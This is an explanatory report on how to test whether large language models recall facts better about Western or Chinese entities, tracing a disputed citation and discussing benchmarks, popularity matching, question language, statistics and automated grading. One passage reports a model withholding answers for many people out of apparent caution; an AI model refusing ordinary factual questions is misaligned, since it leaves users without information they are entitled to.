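# Western-centric and China-centric knowledge in large language models: how to test factual recall by region, and what the tests show

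## The claim and where it comes from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Their accuracy varies by topic, and it may depend on which part of the world a question concerns. People often say that models from the United States answer most accurately about Europe and North America, and that models from China do so about China. These patterns are usually called Western-centric and China-centric.

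### How a model holds facts

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. They don't enter facts one at a time. If many pages mention that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, training adjusts the parameters to make "Boardwalk" a more likely next word in sentences about that gig. Whatever the model can later state about the band comes from the same parameters.

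*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measured how much factual knowledge language models store by training them, the largest with about 11 billion parameters, to answer questions with no article to read or database to search. It called this task "closed-book question answering". In this report, *closed-book recall* likewise means answering a factual question from what the model learned in training, without web search or supplied documents. An *entity* is the named thing a fact is about, such as a person, place, firm, event or work. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as a statement that links two entities, so one can ask about it from either side. For example, one can ask where Oasis first played or who first played at the Boardwalk, and a model that gets one right may get the other wrong.

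A wrong answer can have several causes, which matters when someone concludes from a low score that a model "doesn't know" Africa or China. The training text may have lacked the fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that models with known training data answered more accurately, at every size, when those data supported the answer. Or the text may have contained the fact, but training stored it too coarsely because a great many facts have to fit into a finite set of parameters. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) splits closed-book error into these two parts, missing coverage and lossy storage.

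Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it when asked an ordinary question. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the source text up to the point just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model produced the answer in more than half of its gradable tries. They also asked four plain questions about each fact, two in each direction, and counted it as known only if the model passed all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (first generating intermediate text). The leading models had encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, with a gap that often exceeded 25%.

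So a model can score badly on a region even when it has stored most of the facts being tested. The 95–98% figure is probably too high for regional knowledge, because developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, and a lot of local knowledge never appears there.

### The models in the claim

The claim concerns three model families released to the public in the same week of March 2023. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes GPT-4. ChatGLM comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, date its first release to 14 March and describe a small version trained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese and English. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched ERNIE on 16 March, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023).

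In this report, a *Western model* is one whose developer is based in North America or Europe, and a *Chinese model* is one whose developer is based in China. The labels don't indicate what data a model was trained on. For example, ChatGLM is a Chinese model trained on a lot of English text.

All three are now old. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten models on traditional Chinese culture, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan 5.0-Preview (Wenxin Yiyan is the Chinese name for ERNIE). Even a solid finding about the 2023 models would need checking again on their successors.

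### Two citations that lead nowhere

The version of the claim that names GPT-4, ERNIE and ChatGLM comes from *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Situ and Ye, 2026). The authors, who work at a consulting firm in Shenzhen, make the claim in their review of earlier research, before describing their own experiment on which brands models mention. They credit "Navigli et al. (2023)" with showing that GPT-4 favours European and North American entities over "Asian and African counterparts", and "Cao et al. (2023)" with showing that ERNIE and ChatGLM have the opposite bias, favouring Chinese entities. They say both studies deal with factual knowledge, and give "Who is the president of X?" as an example.

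GPT-4 is supposedly weak on Africa and Asia, whereas the supposed strength of ERNIE and ChatGLM covers only China. A model could therefore favour China and still do as badly as GPT-4 on Kenya or Bangladesh.

Huang and colleagues' reference list contains neither work. Only one of the seven works cited in their passage on cultural bias is among its eleven entries. The paper shows other signs of carelessness. It seems to list *GEO* (2023), a paper on making web content more visible in AI answers, under the wrong title, and it dates its data collection to November and December 2026, although it went online in January 2026. None of this makes the claim wrong, but anyone checking it has to infer from surname, year and subject which works Huang and colleagues had in mind.

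"Navigli et al." probably refers to *Biases in Large Language Models*, by Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023). *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) also cites it as a source on social bias in language models. It is a survey that explains how the choice of training text biases a model, then goes through eleven kinds of social bias, including gender, age, nationality, religion and culture. It illustrates them with sentence completions from GPT-2, GPT-3 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, with each example picked from five completions. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a survey, but it doesn't show how often the models produce biased completions. Under nationality, GPT-3 continues "They are Chinese, so" with "they are not very good at English". This is a stereotype about Chinese people and doesn't measure how many facts GPT-3 can recall about China. The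 survey mentions GPT-4 only in passing, and it includes no recall test by region and no tests of Chinese models.

The survey does give a reason to expect the GPT-4 half of the claim to be true. More than half of Wikipedia's editors give English as their primary language, though it is the mother tongue of only 5.2% of the world's population, and just 3% of those English-language editors live in India. People in different places also write about different things. Navigli and colleagues point out that events in the British royal family interest many people in Britain but very few in Japan, where more people follow the imperial family. When discussing sport, they write that a model's predictions will "favor entities that appear in Wikipedia over entities that do not". This is the nearest the article comes to the claim. It is a prediction based on the make-up of the training text, and nobody had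 measured the effect. Someone may have stretched it into a result about GPT-4 and continents, but that is a guess.

"Cao et al." most likely refers to *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023). Researchers on culture and language models use "Cao et al., 2023" for that work, and *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) gives the full reference. But they tend to cite it for the opposite of what Huang and colleagues attribute to it. For example, *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (2024) cites it among its sources on bias against non-Western cultures.

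The study concerns values. Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 24 questions of the Hofstede Culture Survey, a questionnaire for comparing national cultures. A typical question asks how important it is to have enough time for one's personal life, with five answers ranging from "of utmost importance" to "of very little or no importance". Each group of four answers gives a score on one of six dimensions, such as individualism or long-term orientation. The researchers asked ChatGPT to answer for an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish person, in English and in the language of each country.

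They then compared the order of ChatGPT's six scores for each country with the order of real people's scores there, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. With their main English prompt, the correlation was 0.70 for the United States and −0.77 for China. Asking in Chinese raised the figure for China to 0.54. They conclude that ChatGPT fits American culture best. This is weak evidence, because there are only six scores per country and none of the three correlations is statistically significant. The survey also has no questions about named entities, and ChatGPT was the only model tested, so the study provides no evidence about ERNIE or ChatGLM.

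Could Huang and colleagues have meant some other Cao? Two more papers from 2023 are close enough to consider.

*Cultural Adaptation of Recipes* (Cao, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) has the same first author as the values study and did test a Chinese model. GPT-4 and ChatGLM2, the second generation of ChatGLM, rewrote English recipes for Chinese cooks and Chinese recipes for English-speaking ones, and human raters scored the results from 1 to 7. For recipes going into Chinese, GPT-4 scored 4.4 on cultural appropriateness and ChatGLM2 scored 4.1, although ChatGLM2 was slightly ahead on grammar, consistency and faithfulness to the original dish. Adapting recipes is a different task from recalling facts, and the comparison did not include ERNIE. The paper also cites "Cao et al., 2023" among several works on bias towards Western, English-speaking culture.

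The other candidate, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023), has a different Cao as its first author. It covers the right subject: how language models acquire, maintain, update and use knowledge. But it is a review of existing studies and appeared in the same month that ERNIE and ChatGLM went public, so it is unlikely to contain a new finding about either. If another paper by a Cao fits, Huang and colleagues left no way to find it.

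### What "favours" could mean

The claim that a model favours European entities can mean that it recalls more facts about them, names them more often, or rates them more highly. These meanings call for different tests, and a model can favour European entities on one test but not on another.

The 2023 study that comes closest to supporting the claim about ERNIE is *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, by Wang, Jiao and colleagues. They asked models in various languages to list ten examples of things such as public holidays, songs, books or mountains, without specifying a country. They then counted how many belonged to the culture of the language used. Asked in Chinese, ERNIE averaged 7.6 out of ten and GPT-4 only 1.8. Asked in English, ERNIE averaged 6.0 and GPT-4 7.5. These results look very much like the claim, but they measure which examples the models gave when no country was specified,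 so they don't show that GPT-4 doesn't know Chinese culture.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why that would be a mistake. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the plain question in languages other than English, on average 1.4 of the ten items fitted the culture. When they put the words "In the culture of" and the name of the language in front, the average went up to 9.9. For Chinese holidays, ChatGPT had offered Thanksgiving and Halloween; now it offered the Lantern Festival and Tomb Sweeping Day. It had the knowledge all along and was not using it by default. (This was ChatGPT, and the authors do not report the same check for GPT-4, but I can't-tell-from-a-list is the general lesson.)

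*Do language models favor their home countries?* reports an experiment in which four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4o, rated six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Whether DeepSeek "favours" Xi therefore depends on whether its rating of him is compared with its ratings of other leaders or with other models' ratings of him. The paper uses *absolute bias* for comparisons within one model and *relative bias* for comparisons across models.

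### Three readings of the claim about knowledge

The same ambiguity remains once "favours" means "knows more facts about". Take the statement that a Chinese model is China-centric. On one reading, it gets a higher score than a Western model on questions about China. On another, it has a *regional gap*: it scores higher on China than it does on, say, Europe. The remaining reading is about the *difference of gaps*, which compares one model's regional gap with another's:

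(A home − A away) − (B home − B away)

Here A is the model in question and B is the model it is up against. "Home" is A's home region and "away" is some other region, and both models answer the same questions about each. With invented scores, in per cent, it is easy to make any one of the readings true while the other two are false:

| Chinese model (A): China / Europe | Western model (B): China / Europe | A's lead on China | A's regional gap | Difference of gaps |
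|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 90 | 60 / 70 | +20 | −10 | 0 |
| 55 / 50 | 65 / 60 | −10 | +5 | 0 |
| 50 / 60 | 55 / 85 | −5 | −10 | +20 |

In the top row, the Chinese model outscores the Western model by 20 points on both China and Europe, so its lead on China reflects better overall performance. In the middle row, both models score higher on China than on Europe by the same margin, probably because the questions about China are easier. In the bottom row, the Chinese model scores lower than the Western model on both regions, and lower on China than on Europe, but it trails the Western model by 20 points less on China than on Europe.

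The difference of gaps is the most useful of the three measures for the claim as people usually make it, because it cancels out overall ability and question difficulty. The cancellation is exact only if a better model gains the same number of points on both sets of questions, which cannot happen once scores get close to 100. The measure is also purely relative. In the bottom row, the Chinese model scores 10 points higher on the European questions, and the difference is +20 only because the Western model scores 30 points higher on them. Taken alone, the +20 would support calling GPT-4 Western-centric just as well as calling ERNIE China-centric. Telling which model is lopsided also requires each model's regional gap and some assurance that the questions were equally hard.

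The failed citations leave open whether the claim is true. The make-up of Wikipedia gives some reason to believe it, as does a test on traditional Chinese medicine, cited in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024), in which Chinese models averaged 78.4% and Western models 35.9%. But that test covers a single subject, and one that favors the Chinese models. Calculating a regional gap, and then comparing the gaps of Chinese and Western models, also requires the same models' scores on comparable questions about another region, and the only way to get those scores is to run the test.

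## Choosing countries, entities and facts for a test

The tester has to decide which places make up each region, where to find entities from those places, which entities to include and what to ask about them. A careless choice at any step can produce a regional gap unrelated to the models, or hide a real one.

### Regions and doubtful cases

There is no agreed list of Western or Asian countries. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023), a collection of test facts balanced between regions, lists 21 countries as Western, including Australia and New Zealand but no Scandinavian or eastern European ones. Its list of 13 Asian countries has a separate entry for Taiwan but omits India. The World Bank's region "East Asia & Pacific" groups China with Japan, Australia and tiny island states such as Tuvalu, so a model could do badly on that region because of the islands alone. Since the claim about ERNIE and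 ChatGLM concerns China, a test of it should treat China as a region by itself.

The safest course is to label Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from China, so that researchers can later report the scores either separately or combined without going back to the questions. The test should leave out questions whose answer depends on Taiwan's political status, since they measure which official line a model follows.

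Firms can be harder to assign to a region. HSBC began in Hong Kong and has its headquarters in London. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Gothenburg, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. Sorting firms by headquarters is easy and consistent, but it counts Volvo as Swedish and ignores its Chinese ownership. The tester should write down the sorting rule before seeing any scores and mark the doubtful cases. If reassigning or removing those cases changes the gap between regions much, the gap depends on how the tester classified them.

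### Where the entities come from

Most test makers start from Wikipedia or its sister database, Wikidata, which stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Both are free and multilingual, and a researcher can get every bridge in China that Wikidata lists with one query. But neither covers the world evenly, so a random sample would lean heavily towards the West. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) cites research showing that Wikipedia's coverage leans strongly towards the United States and Western Europe and differs a lot between language editions. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that Wikidata has 5.5 times as many people of Western European and North American nationality as one would expect from population, and only 0.27 times as many from the Global South.

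A test in two languages also needs each entity's name in both, which skews the sample further. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) notes that 11 languages account for half of Wikidata's content. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that fewer than 15% of Wikidata's less-viewed entities have a name in Chinese. Dropping those without one removes most of the obscure entities, and the European ones that remain are probably unusually well known in China. Keleg and Magdy dropped every fact that lacked a label in either language, and they acknowledge that this may have removed culturally relevant facts.

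Baidu Baike, the Chinese-language encyclopedia that Baidu runs, has the opposite bias. It is a much better source for Chinese schools, products and television series, and probably a worse one for French villages. Chinese censorship also limits what it can cover. Because Baidu develops ERNIE, a test drawn from Baike would take its questions from an encyclopedia run by the developer of one of the models being tested.

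The best remedy is to draw Chinese entities from both Baike and Wikipedia and report a separate score for each source. If ERNIE leads only on the Baike entities, the choice of source explains part of its lead.

### Matching for popularity

Models tend to recall more about well-known things. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked three models for everything they knew about 600 Wikipedia entities, grouped by the number of statements each has on Wikidata. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least documented group and 47% for the best documented. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 produced 35% and 47%. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, produced about 9% for every group. So if the European entities in a test are more famous than the Chinese ones, a gap can appear even if region makes no difference.

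Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about famous entities right and 40% of those about obscure ones, wherever they come from. All numbers in this table are invented:

| Sample of 100 questions | Famous | Obscure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, unmatched | 75 | 25 | 70% |
| China, unmatched | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| Europe, matched | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| China, matched | 50 | 50 | 60% |

*Popularity matching* means choosing entities from different regions that are about equally well documented. The regional gap is 20 points in the unmatched samples and disappears when the entities are matched.

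Nobody can directly measure how well a model's training text documents an entity. Page views on English Wikipedia are one substitute. Calderon and colleagues used page visits to sort their facts by popularity, and call them a "reasonable but imperfect proxy". *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that English page views had a correlation of 0.77 with whether models recognised an entity, on a small set of 78 questions. For the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article, the correlation was 0.50 on a larger set, and this number added nothing once page views were known. Keleg and Magdy preferred the length of the Wikipedia article, because ranking by visits would push down groups that Wikipedia already neglects.

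The weakness of English page views is that they measure fame only among readers of English. A Chinese entity with as many English views as a Belgian one probably has far more written about it in Chinese, which should help a Chinese model. Matching entities a second time on Chinese-language views would show how much this affects the result.

Matching within bands of popularity is also better than equalising the averages, because fame may not help recall equally in every region. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) compares how well models reproduce lists of scholars' co-authors, separating highly cited from little-cited scholars in each region. Being highly cited had the strongest effect in East and South-East Asia for Llama 4 Scout, but in North America for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

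A matched sample shows whether region matters when entities are equally famous. To measure how well a model serves people in Chengdu who ask about ordinary local things, a tester needs an unmatched sample, in which obscure entities are as common as they are in real use.

### Facts with one stable answer

Huang and colleagues' example, "Who is the president of X?", is a poor test question because the answer changes. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) cites a finding that 24–64% of the time-sensitive items in popular factual datasets have outdated answers. A newer model that gives the current answer is then marked wrong, and this happens more for countries that change leaders often.

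A time limit in the question keeps the answer from changing. For example, a tester can ask which branches of a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024 instead of where the chain has branches. But in the study that used this method, every model tested did worse on questions with a time limit than on timeless ones. The questions about each region therefore need the same share of both types.

A test also needs to ask for the same kinds of fact in each region. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, fame helped models much more with names than with dates, such as founding years. If the European questions ask who designed a bridge and the Chinese ones ask when it opened, the models will look Western-centric even if the bridges are equally famous.

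Some facts also have several correct answers. Keleg and Magdy accept any of a person's nationalities, and they accept "English" where Wikidata has "American English". Without such rules, scores depend on how finely Wikidata's editors described each country.

### One question for every country: WorldBench

One way to keep questions comparable is to ask the same ones about every country. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) did this with 11 World Bank statistics: population, GDP, GDP per employed person, unemployment, maternal mortality, women's share of seats in parliament, education spending, access to electricity, farmland, CO2 emissions and renewable energy. Each statistic covered about 200 countries, for a total of 2,225 questions per model. *WorldBench* tested 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2.

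The prompt showed a worked example about Switzerland and told the model to reply with a number only. A program then extracted the number, which worked 88.9% of the time, and Moayeri and colleagues left the other responses out. They compared each answer, *a*, with the average of the World Bank's figures for the past three years, *b*:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

If unemployment is 5% and the model answers 4%, the error is |4 − 5| / 5 = 0.2. A perfect answer has an error of 0, and the error can never exceed 1. An answer ten times too high, 50%, has an error of |50 − 5| / 50 = 0.9, so even larger mistakes increase the error only slightly.

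Averaged over all models and statistics, the error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about one and a half times the North American figure. The error also rose as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all rich, and 13 of them were European. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and for nearly all models this gap was far larger than the gaps between random groups of countries.

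In one check, they replaced Switzerland with Mali in the worked example. Among the open models, the only ones included in this check, the difference between Sub-Saharan Africa and North America fell from 0.169 to 0.087. They call the reduction slight, but it is about half, which weakens their result, although a gap remained with either example. Presumably the example's figures influenced some models' answers, and Swiss figures are a better guide to Canada's than to Chad's.

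Four of the 20 models were Chinese, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Moayeri and colleagues report the gap between each model's best and worst regions, but not each model's results for China. With only 11 questions per country, those results would not have allowed much of a comparison. WorldBench is good evidence that the models of 2023 recalled statistics about rich Western countries more accurately, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Chinese models are China-centric.

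Newer models show a similar pattern. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found the lowest scores on African and Asian content. But 78% of their questions are about North America, and their annotators picked popular topics without matching popularity across regions, so differences in popularity could explain part of the gap.

### Balancing facts between regions: LAMA and DLAMA

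The other design uses equal numbers of facts about people, places and works from each region. It was a response to a fault in LAMA, an earlier test introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). LAMA used sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word highly. The largest part covered 41 relations from Wikidata (kinds of fact, such as place of birth), with up to 1,000 facts each. All of these facts came from a dataset that links Wikidata to English Wikipedia, so anything without English text was left out.

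Keleg and Magdy found that 63.6% of the facts in LAMA's relations about people or places concerned the 21 countries they classed as Western. In mLAMA, the translated version, "French" was the right answer to 60% of the questions about people's native language, so a model that always answered "French" would have scored 60% on them.

For DLAMA they went straight to Wikidata. They sorted people by citizenship and places by location, ranked the facts by the length of the longest Wikipedia article about the subject in any relevant language, and took up to 1,000 per relation from each region. This gave 78,259 facts in three pairs: Arab and Western, Asian and Western, and South American and Western. They then tested versions of BERT, a small Google model from 2018, by having each one choose from a list of possible answers:

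| Model and language of the questions | Non-Western facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic BERT, Arabic | 33.6% (Arab) | 23.0% |
| English BERT, English | 27.5% (Arab) | 31.3% |
| Korean BERT, Korean | 22.1% (Asian) | 19.5% |
| English BERT, English | 38.3% (Asian) | 31.9% |

Keleg and Magdy conclude that single-language models tend to do better on facts from nearby cultures. The difference of gaps supports this for Arabic, where it is (33.6 − 23.0) − (27.5 − 31.3) = 14.4 points, but not for Korean. The Korean model scored 2.6 points higher on Asian facts than on Western ones, but the English model scored 6.4 points higher, so the difference of gaps is −3.8 points.

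Equal numbers of facts were also hard to get. Wikidata supplied 1,000 Western facts about record labels but only 166 Arab ones, and there were similar shortages for television networks and music genres. Questions about these relations are hard, so having more of them lowers the Western average. On the ten relations with 1,000 facts for each region, English BERT's lead on Western over Arab facts is 9.9 points, compared with 3.8 across all relations. About half of the 9.9-point lead comes from one relation, the original language of a film or other work, where the model scored 88.9% on Western facts and 36.1% on Arab ones. It answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab works, so many of its correct answers for Western works may have been the same guess. Testers should therefore compare the regions on each relation before trusting an average.

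Despite these problems, this design is better than WorldBench for testing the claim about GPT-4 and ERNIE, because it can supply hundreds of questions about China alone.

### Discarding easy questions

Test makers often throw out questions that models find easy, since a question every model gets right doesn't separate better models from worse ones. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how this filtering affects rankings, using 18 models and four English tests of reasoning about text. They used each model in turn to filter out easy questions, then ranked all the models on what remained. Almost every model fell several places when it had served as the filter, and none rose. Rankings in general became unstable, and filtering with stronger models left behind more of the items on which human annotators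 disagreed.

Those were not recall tests, but recall tests can have the same problem. In another invented example, a test has 100 questions about Europe and 100 about China. A Western model gets 80 of the European questions right and 50 of the Chinese ones. A Chinese model gets 60 of each right, and whether it knows an answer is unrelated to whether the Western model does. If the test maker discards every question the Western model got right, 20 European and 50 Chinese questions remain. The Western model now scores zero on both regions, so its 30-point gap disappears, while the Chinese model still scores about 60% on each. Other Western models would also score lower, to the extent that they know the same facts.

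If far more questions survive filtering for one region than for another, the filter may be biased. It is fairer to filter with a mixed panel of models and discard only the questions that every model answers correctly, as the Chinese SimpleQA benchmark did. Keeping the easy questions is fairer still, but less efficient.

### How many questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is

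1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, 323 questions give a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and 1,000 give about 3.1.

Measuring the difference between two models' regional gaps takes more questions, because it combines four scores, each with its own error. If the four vary independently, the margin of error is double that of a single score, or 10.9 points with 323 questions per region and 6.2 with 1,000. Matching the single-score margin would take four times as many questions. But both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, which cancels some of the error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margins fall to 7.7 and 4.4 points.

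Even then, a test will often miss a real difference that is only slightly larger than its margin of error. On the same assumptions, a test needs about 390 questions per region to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between gaps, and about 1,570 per region for a 5-point difference. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations.

All these figures assume that the tester picked each question separately. Ten questions about each of 100 firms provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones, because a model that knows who founded a firm probably knows where it is based. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

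### Doing without preset questions

Preset questions may miss many of the facts a model can state about a region, however carefully the questions are sampled. Giordano and Razniewski propose instead asking the model to list every fact it can about a named entity. A second model then checks the list against the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and *recall* is the share of the facts in the sources that the model listed.

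The test, run in September and October 2026, covered 20 models, four of them Chinese. GPT-5.4 came first overall, with 67% precision and 26% recall. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, came fourth, with 53% precision and 27% recall. Results were compared by subject and by popularity but not by region.

In a regional version, the test maker would no longer choose the facts, so there would be no worry that one region got harder ones. The test might show that a Chinese model gives much more information about Chinese firms than another model does, even if both can name the founders. The test maker would still have to choose the entities. Giordano and Razniewski drew theirs from Wikipedia and had Llama 4 Scout, an American model, discard any that it rated as uninformative or ambiguous. This filter could easily remove more Chinese entities than European ones.

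The reference documents would matter even more. Twenty documents contained only 41% of the information found in 200, and a true statement that the sources don't support lowers a model's precision just as a false one does. If facts about a small firm in Sichuan appear only on Chinese websites, stating them would lower a model's precision unless the tester also searched in Chinese.

Recall on an open-ended test also depends on how readily a model answers. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute to deliberate caution. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% when they raised its reasoning effort. If a model withholds more answers about Chinese people than about European ones, an open-ended test would mistake this for a lack of knowledge about China, so it would need direct questions about the same people as a check.

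## Choosing the language of the questions and scoring the answers

After choosing a balanced set of facts, the tester has to decide which language to ask in and what counts as a correct answer. A poor decision on either can create a false regional gap or hide a real one.

### Why the language matters

A model can learn a fact from Chinese text and still fail to give it when asked in English. If almost every page about a noodle chain in Chengdu is in Chinese, the training data will contain few examples that link the chain's name in Latin letters to its founder. Testing only in English would then understate the model's recall of facts about China, and testing only in Chinese could do the same for facts about Europe.

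Chinese names also lose information in Latin letters. "Wang Wei" could be an eighth-century poet, the founder of the courier company SF Express, or a fighter pilot who died in a collision with an American plane in 2001. The three names are written differently in Chinese characters. English names can be ambiguous too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini, when asked about Michael Collins, replied that there were two famous men of that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The grading model counted this as a refusal. A short description, such as "the Tang dynasty poet Wang Wei", removes the ambiguity. Since a description is also a hint, the European questions need one as well.

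Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, measured how much the language affects GPT-4. Early in 2024 they asked it, in nine languages, for biographies of people who were leading their countries in 2015. Their software translated each biography into English, split it into single statements and checked these against English Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports:

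| Language of the request | Africa | America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| Korean | 48.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 |

When asked in Chinese, GPT-4 gave more correct facts about Eastern Asia than about any other part of the world. This is weak evidence of a home advantage, because the Eastern Asia figure covers only three leaders (Xi Jinping, Shinzo Abe and Park Geun-hye) and counts facts, so longer biographies raise it. By percentage, Asia as a whole scored slightly lower than Europe in Chinese and slightly higher in English. These differences could easily be due to chance, since there are only about 20 leaders per continent and scores vary a lot from leader to leader.

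The drop across the whole Chinese row is much bigger. GPT-4 averaged 61.5% in English and 48.7% in Chinese, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70% to 43% and Claude 3 Sonnet from 62% to 19%, while GPT-4o fell only from 58% to 53%. A comparison using only Chinese questions would therefore depend heavily on each model's proficiency in Chinese, regardless of how well it recalls facts about China.

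Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, put 70 factual questions to five models in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. The questions were about "your country", such as its name or international dialling code. They counted how many answers fitted the country of the question's language and how many fitted the country of the model's main training language. According to the human raters, 56% of the English answers from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 fitted the United States and 9% fitted China. Of the Chinese answers from Meta's Llama 3, 53% fitted China and 16% fitted the United States.

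So the language of the question had more influence than the model's origin. But like Wang and colleagues' lists of holidays and songs, this experiment shows which country a model assumes when the question doesn't name one. It doesn't show, for example, whether Qwen1.5 knows China's dialling code. GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country, a sensible answer but not usable data. A recall question should therefore name the country it is about.

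### Crossing region with language

The best design is to ask about both regions in both languages, which gives each model four scores. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| China | 55% | 70% |
| Europe | 75% | 60% |

Testing this model only in English would show a 20-point gap in favour of Europe, while testing it only in Chinese would show a 10-point gap in favour of China. Asking about each region in its own language, which may seem fairest, compares 70% with 75% and leaves no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the region and how much from the language.

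To compare two models, the tester fills in this table for each and calculates the difference of gaps separately for English and for Chinese. If a Chinese model is relatively stronger on China in both languages, the choice of language can't explain the result. If it is relatively stronger only in Chinese, "China-centric" may still fairly describe the answers users in China get, but not the knowledge the model has stored.

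English is not the home language of most of Europe, which is a weakness of the four-cell design. A model may have learned about a Bavarian brewery mainly from German pages. Chinese questions about China then have a home-language advantage that English questions about Bavaria lack. The tester can either restrict the European questions to Britain and Ireland or add a German column for German entities.

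### Answer formats

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but guessing shrinks the gaps. With four options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score

k + (1 − k) / 4

On questions with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers about Europe and 40% of those about China, and guesses the rest, would score about 70% and 55%, so a real gap of 20 points shows up as 15. Badly chosen wrong options can distort the scores more than guessing does. If a question asks who directed a Chinese film and only one of the four names is Chinese, the model can pick that name even if the film's title never appeared in its training data. It is hard to write equally tempting wrong answers for two regions, and a test maker will probably write better ones for the region they know better.

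Short answers avoid this, because the model has to produce the name or date itself, but each question must have exactly one right answer. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese, excludes, for example, the question of when the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen came to the throne, because he did so twice, in 1435 and 1457.

Long texts, such as the biographies in Multi-FAct, show more of what a model can say about someone, but their scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4's biographies in Bengali were nearly as accurate as those in English (58% against 61%) but contained far fewer facts. Shafayat and colleagues also note that their method gives as much credit for saying that someone attended "a renowned university" as for naming MIT. A model can therefore improve its percentage by writing less and staying vague, so tests that use long texts should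 report the number of correct facts as well as the percentage.

Short answers seem the best choice for testing the claim about GPT-4 and ERNIE. They measure recall fairly directly and make it practical to ask the hundreds of questions per region needed for the statistical analysis.

### Grading by a second model

Most testers use another language model to score the answers, because there are too many to mark by hand. This works much better if the grader is given the correct answer. Shafayat and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human ones. When GPT-3.5 judged statements from memory, it overestimated the accuracy of the biographies by 28 points on average. When it could read relevant Wikipedia passages, the error was still 17.5 points. The combination of methods they chose was off by less than half a point on average. Relying on a grader's memory is especially risky in a regional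 test, because the grader's own recall may also vary by region.

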